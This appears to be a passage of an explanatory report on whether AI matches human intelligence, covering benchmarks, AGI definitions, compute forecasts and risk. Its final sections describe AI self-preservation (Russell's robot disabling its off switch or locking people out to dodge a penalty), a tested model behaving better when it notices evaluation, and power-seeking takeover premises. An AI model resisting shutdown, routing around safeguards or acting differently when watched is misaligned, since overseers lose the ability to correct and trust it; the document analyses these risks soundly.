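When a person passes a bar exam, we assume they can also read a contract, remember a client and notice when a question makes no sense, because these abilities usually go together in people. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* warns against taking a benchmark's name too literally when a model does well on it. A model that beats people on a test called "reading comprehension" may not understand texts as well as they do.

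Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared the scores on 12 tests of 591 sufficiently different models from a public database. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, as people do, and the scores fitted a single general factor of ability. Larger models scored higher on this factor, though further increases in size helped less.

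This is some evidence that the 12 tests measure something in common. But Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor is intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has gained from training. A model trained on more text of every kind would improve on all the tests. In HellaSwag, one of their reasoning tests, the model picks which of four sentences best continues a story. A person needs some common sense to do this, but the task is also very close to what a language model practises throughout pretraining.

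Memory tests can have the opposite problem. Repeating a list of nine digits is hard for people because they can hold only a few items in mind. A model has the digits in its input the whole time, so a perfect score is weak evidence about its memory.

A model may also reach the same answer as people in a different way. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe a study in which models and people judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models gave confident verdicts even when told that the evidence was uncertain.

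A system can still be intelligent if it reaches its answers differently from people, just as calculators and people add numbers differently and both get the right sum. The difference matters if the system's method fails when the problem changes. The news study shows a difference of this kind, because a person who relied on the model's verdicts would be misled in the uncertain cases.

### Can contamination explain the high scores?

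Contamination occurs when a test's questions, or very similar ones, appear in a model's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues note that companies sometimes raise their models' scores this way, and recommend rewording questions or using new ones that test the same skill.

The problem is more serious for some tests than others. Most of Humanity's Last Exam is public, so some of the increase in scores could come from contamination. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes its cases with their diagnoses, so a model's training data may include some of them. FrontierMath is mostly private, but OpenAI funded much of it and had access to many of the problems. Epoch withheld some Tier 4 problems from OpenAI, and a model that scores 97.6% cannot have missed many of those.

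Forecasting questions and open problems avoid contamination, because no model can train on the outcome of an event that has not happened or on a counterexample that nobody has found. Contamination may therefore have inflated particular scores, but it cannot explain why models do well in general. Familiarity is harder to rule out, because a model can practise on thousands of problems of the same type. People also do better on problems of a type they have practised.

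### The claim that human-level AI is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argued that it does. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they judge intelligence by breadth (ability in several areas) and depth (strong performance within them). They argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like mind or abilities beyond those of people, requirements that together would exclude every individual person.

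They then consider three levels of evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In a 2025 test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people.
- **Expert level:** gold medals in olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

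Chen and colleagues conclude that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that the third is unnecessary because few people reach it. Much as Hinton does, they answer the objection that models make things up by saying that people also have false memories and biases.

This argument is persuasive against anyone who demands more from a machine than from a person, but it deals less well with missing abilities. The academics use Hawking to show that a mind can lack something important and still be intelligent, but Hawking could remember his work from the week before. A closer case is Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events after brain surgery in 1953. His IQ was above average, so most people would call him intelligent, yet he needed care for the rest of his life. Models may similarly be generally intelligent in one reasonable sense and still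 lack an ability that a typical adult depends on every day.

*Nature* published a short reply by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Gary Marcus, who also contributed to *A Definition of AGI*. In a longer version, they say that AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues weakened it to good performance on tests. They add that models lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and rely on people to set up and check their work.

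Part of that reply is now less convincing. It dismisses AI proofs of open problems as mostly the rapid recombination of known techniques, and notes that some problems remain open only because they are obscure. But it is hard to call the invariant subspace problem obscure. The point about reliability remains more convincing, because Astra can do much less when it has to succeed 80% of the time.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself. It says the *Nature* comment switches from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as though they were the same.

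Breadth and level of ability are separate. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas early language models were general but not very capable. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived when models acquired language, because predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world. He and Peter Norvig had already written in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in 2023 that the most important parts of AGI existed. Researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet.

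Companies use the term AGI even more loosely. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. According to Huxiu, when asked whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that AGI was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a concept about the company's mission. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society found that neither man had given a definition or a test.

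### Is human intelligence general at all?

All these comparisons take people as the standard for generality, which Yann LeCun thinks is a mistake. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general to themselves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he gave chess as an example, saying "we suck" at it. A good chess program searches enormous numbers of possible moves, which the human brain has too little memory to do.

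Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that brains are general because, given enough time, memory and data, they could in theory learn anything a computer can compute. He also found it amazing that people could invent chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

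LeCun and three colleagues replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, because real brains have little of either and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. People don't notice this because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

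Suppose a panel has 60 switches, and a rule determines whether a lamp is on for each combination. There are 2⁶⁰ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁸ combinations, so a rule with no pattern takes that many bits to store, more than 2,000 times the 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits that 100 trillion synapses might hold. Almost all possible rules for this panel are therefore too big for a brain or a trillion-parameter model to learn.

But most problems people care about have patterns, unlike a panel with random rules, and people have learned to solve a remarkable variety of them, including many that their ancestors never faced. Hassabis is right about that variety, but his appeal to unlimited time and memory would also apply to a cheap laptop, which nobody would call generally intelligent just because it could compute anything computable if it had unlimited memory.

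Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also do useful things that people cannot. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This is close to Hinton's argument about learning speed, although LeCun doubts that language models can achieve this kind of intelligence. Later in 2026, according to The Decoder, he still maintained that they are not intelligent, because intelligence is what you use "when you don't know".

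If LeCun is right that people can do only a limited range of things, a machine would only need to be better at those things to surpass them. Human breadth would then be less of an obstacle to Hinton's conclusion than it seems.

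## Can such comparisons forecast when machines will surpass people, and what follows for risk?

People have used the size of the brain to forecast AI since 1950. They have mostly been right about when computers would reach a given size or speed, but much less reliable about what those computers could do.

### Forecasts from storage and speed

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing compared the storage capacity of brains and computers. Estimates for the brain then ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and he thought only a small fraction was used for higher thinking. He therefore expected 10⁹ bits to be enough for a machine to hold a convincing written conversation. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling such a machine from a person after five minutes.

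Turing was right about storage, since an ordinary home computer had about 10⁹ bits of memory by 2000, but no program could hold such a conversation then. In the 2025 test that GPT-4.5 did well on, judges also took Llama 3.1 405B for a human 56% of the time, which meets Turing's standard. Llama's parameters fill about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. It therefore met the standard about 25 years late and with thousands of times the storage he expected, though a smaller model might also have passed.

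Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s. The roboticist's calculation, set out in Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, begins with the retina:

- The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second.
- A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1 million × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
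- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

This was a good forecast of hardware. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a $2,000 graphics card that does about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second. Moravec also argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers get better hardware, but the fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005 and nothing like human intelligence followed. One reason is that training a mind takes far more computation than running one. The graphics card would need about 32,000 years to do 10²⁶ operations, roughly the number in a large training run in 2026.

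Also in 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that superhuman AI could arrive by about 2033. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower estimate of the speed required. For the upper estimate, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which gives about 10¹⁷. The figure of 100 signals per second is probably at least 100 times too high, because the brain lacks the energy to signal that often. Bostrom expected computers to reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024, and supercomputers reached those speeds in 2005 and 2018. He later wrote that he considered superintelligence less than 50% likely by 2033.

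### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", which her colleague Holden Karnofsky describes on his blog, Cold Takes, as powerful enough to bring "a new, qualitatively different future". She estimated the cost of training, rather than the speed of a finished machine, from several biological quantities that she called anchors.

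The lifetime anchor assumes that training such an AI takes an amount of computation related to what a brain does while growing up:

1. A brain does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 10²⁴ in its first 32 years.
2. Machines are often less efficient than their natural counterparts, so Cotra raised the requirement to a median of about 10²⁸.
3. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every 3.5 years.
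4. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and that amount would double every 2.5 years. A developer would spend $1 billion on one training run in 2025, and twice as much every two years after that.

Under these assumptions, the median requirement would be about 2 × 10²⁷ operations by 2028 and the budget about 2.6 × 10²⁷, so the budget would first cover the requirement at about that time.

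Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight. Most of the rest went to anchors that assume a network with about the brain's computing speed and use trends in machine learning to estimate how much training it would need. The resulting estimates are far larger, especially if the network must act for months or years before it finds out whether it did well. The highest anchor, about 10⁴¹ operations, represents all the computation in the evolution of animal brains. Overall, Cotra estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022, she moved that date forward to 2040.

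Developers passed the unadjusted 10²⁴ operations in about 2022, and the models of that year did not transform the world. As of December 2026, nobody is known to have reached 10²⁸. Cotra's 2050 date could still be right, but her assumptions about algorithms already look much too cautious.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the criticisms he had heard and defended the method as a way to find rough limits. That use is reasonable, but even the limits depend heavily on inputs other than the brain estimates. When Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put predictions from a forecasting tournament into Cotra's model, the median moved from 2050 to about 2090, although the brain estimates stayed the same.

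### Why size alone predicts poorly

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic's chief science officer published on 4 December 2026, describes how weak the link between size and ability has become. Kaplan (2026) reports that recent gains in capability have come mainly from better algorithms, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were among the world's best when released.

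Even a model's loss, which depends on its size and how much text it was trained on, is an unreliable guide to its ability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives figures from the charts in Kaplan's article. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Losses can be compared only within one company, because each company measures them on different text.

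| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower on capability. The main reason is that OpenAI gave o3 a great deal of reinforcement learning after pretraining. A forecast based on connection counts would miss this kind of improvement, because reinforcement learning adds no parameters.

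Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured algorithmic progress over a longer period. They first used overlaps between the sets of tests that different models had taken to place the models on a single scale. They then compared ability with training compute. According to Epoch AI, this separates gains due to more computation from gains due to better software.

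They estimated that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ / 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. At Cotra's rate, a halving every 3.5 years, it would still take about 6.7 × 10²⁵.

The sixfold figure may not apply to training runs of every size. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In its hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Some apparent software progress may therefore have depended on bigger computers. Kaplan says computation is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, generating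 training data and reinforcement learning.

This also affects regulation, because some leading models may fall below the 10²⁶ training operations that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use to help define which models they cover. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that international agreements based on monitoring large computers would also become harder to enforce. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers "most" Claude models, so the largest may have used more.

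The important point for Hinton's argument is that developers get more out of a given number of parameters each year, while the human brain stays the same. This progress is not evidence that backpropagation is better than the brain's learning method, because all these models still learn by backpropagation.

### Do networks need 100 trillion parameters?

TIME estimated in 2023 that a model could have 100 trillion connections within five years. The largest size a developer has announced is 6 trillion, for Grok 5, so models would have to grow about 17-fold by 2028. Training a conventional network with 100 trillion connections on 20 tokens per connection would take 6 × 10¹⁴ × 2 × 10¹⁵ = 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations, 12,000 times as many as a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A mixture-of-experts model would need far fewer, but still many more than developers use now.

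There is little reason to think that machines need 100 trillion connections to surpass people. Models with a few trillion parameters at most have already proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove. Hinton's own argument also implies that networks should need fewer connections than a brain if they store more knowledge in each one.

Extra parameters might still help with tasks that models do badly. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, larger networks learned more from limited text, so a very large one might learn better from a few experiences at work. But better algorithms might provide the same benefit at lower cost, and nobody has shown that any human ability appears only once a network reaches the brain's size.

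### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts depend mostly on whether AI can speed up AI research. At the start of 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

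Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In three years, models went from adding unreliably to solving famous open problems. Patel accepts that they are much better at answering precise questions than at inventing new fields, but thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. A developer mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and can find out by trying it.

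Some direct evidence also suggests that AI progress is accelerating. The evaluation group METR spent three months inside Anthropic, and its best guess was that AI progress there had become about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also warns that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before the report was made public.

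Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. They calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. Their forecast assumes that developers do not deliberately slow down much, although Anthropic has already postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

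Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In a November debate, published as Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he put the chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029 at 10% to 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, put it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself very quickly with a fixed supply of computers and real-world data.

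Whether progress in AI research speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose it takes a year to double the productivity of AI research. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next takes nine months and the one after that less than seven. If each requires three times as much work, the next takes 18 months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that progress would speed up. Kokotajlo expects automated research to overcome even the models' need for so much data.

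Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. This is not directly comparable with Patel's 2030, because AI could outperform experts at mental work well before machines took over every job. In August 2025 Hinton said a reasonable bet for human-level AI was between five and 20 years, or 2030 to 2045, which includes both dates. He had also said five to 20 years in May 2023.

Recent experience somewhat favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and expert forecasters with strong records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The comparison covers only one short period, and people who were right about benchmarks could still be wrong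 about whether AI research will speed itself up.

### From smarter to dangerous

Hinton fears that people will lose control of AI that is more intelligent than they are. AI agents carry out tasks by setting their own sub-goals, just as a person who wants to go to Europe has the sub-goal of getting to an airport. More control over money, computers or people helps with almost any goal, so Hinton expects a capable agent to seek control even if nobody asked it to, and even if it does not enjoy power or resent people.

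He also points out that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. The only good example he could think of was a baby controlling its mother, which took a lot of evolution to make possible. In December 2024 he estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years.

LeCun replies that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In the 2023 MIT Technology Review article, he said that the most dominating people are not the smartest, and that politics and business provide plenty of examples. He and Anthony Zador had argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that people evolved to seek dominance because it helped them survive and reproduce in social groups. AI has no such history, so engineers would have to give it that drive.

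This addresses the fear that machines will resemble ambitious people, but not Hinton's point about sub-goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made that point to LeCun in a 2019 online debate. He said that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's off. LeCun answered that engineers could add a term to the robot's goals to prevent this.

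LeCun is right that a safeguard can remove a robot's motive to disable its off switch, but Russell is also right that a clever robot may find a way around the safeguard. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for delivering coffee, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it earns 0.9 points on average. If disabling the switch takes effort worth 0.01 points, doing so earns it 0.99, so it disables the switch. With a penalty of 0.5 points for touching the switch, disabling it earns only 0.49, so the robot leaves it alone. But if the robot can keep people out by locking the door with the same effort, and nobody thought to penalise that, it earns 0.99 again.

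Hinton's observation about control is weaker evidence than it seems. Owners and elected officials often direct people who are slightly more intelligent than they are. When one species is much more intelligent than another, the less intelligent one did not choose the other's goals, whereas AI developers influence their models' goals, though imperfectly.

Kaplan presents early test results that give some evidence against a simple link between intelligence and bad behaviour. Anthropic ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions, on four models whose later training took place at about the same time. The scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for the most capable, Fable 5.2. But Fable was also the most likely to notice that it was being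 tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. Kaplan also warns that intensive reinforcement learning can make misbehaviour worse if even one training task rewards the wrong thing.

### The premises a conclusion about danger needs

Hinton's comparison of connections and learning speed is evidence only about how capable digital networks could become. Whether they would be dangerous also depends on their goals, what people let them control and how well safeguards work.

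Carlsmith, whose estimates of the brain's computation Cotra used, set out one version of the missing premises in a 2021 report on AI that seeks power. He estimated the probability of each premise by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, acts on its plans and outperforms them at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
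| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these six probabilities gives about 5%. If Hinton's argument proved that people could build such AI, the first probability would rise to 100%, but the product would rise only to about 8%, because the argument would not settle the other five premises. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, and many researchers would choose quite different numbers.

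Some recent warnings also distinguish the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause a disaster from the chance that it does so. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano also estimates a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can. That risk depends on how well they can align and secure such systems, so he wants them to pause work on better algorithms until those protections are ready.

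The argument that AI could be misused relies on different premises. An AI that has no harmful goals of its own and does exactly what it is told could still help someone carry out a cyberattack or seize power. The danger depends on who can use the system, what they want and whether others can stop them.
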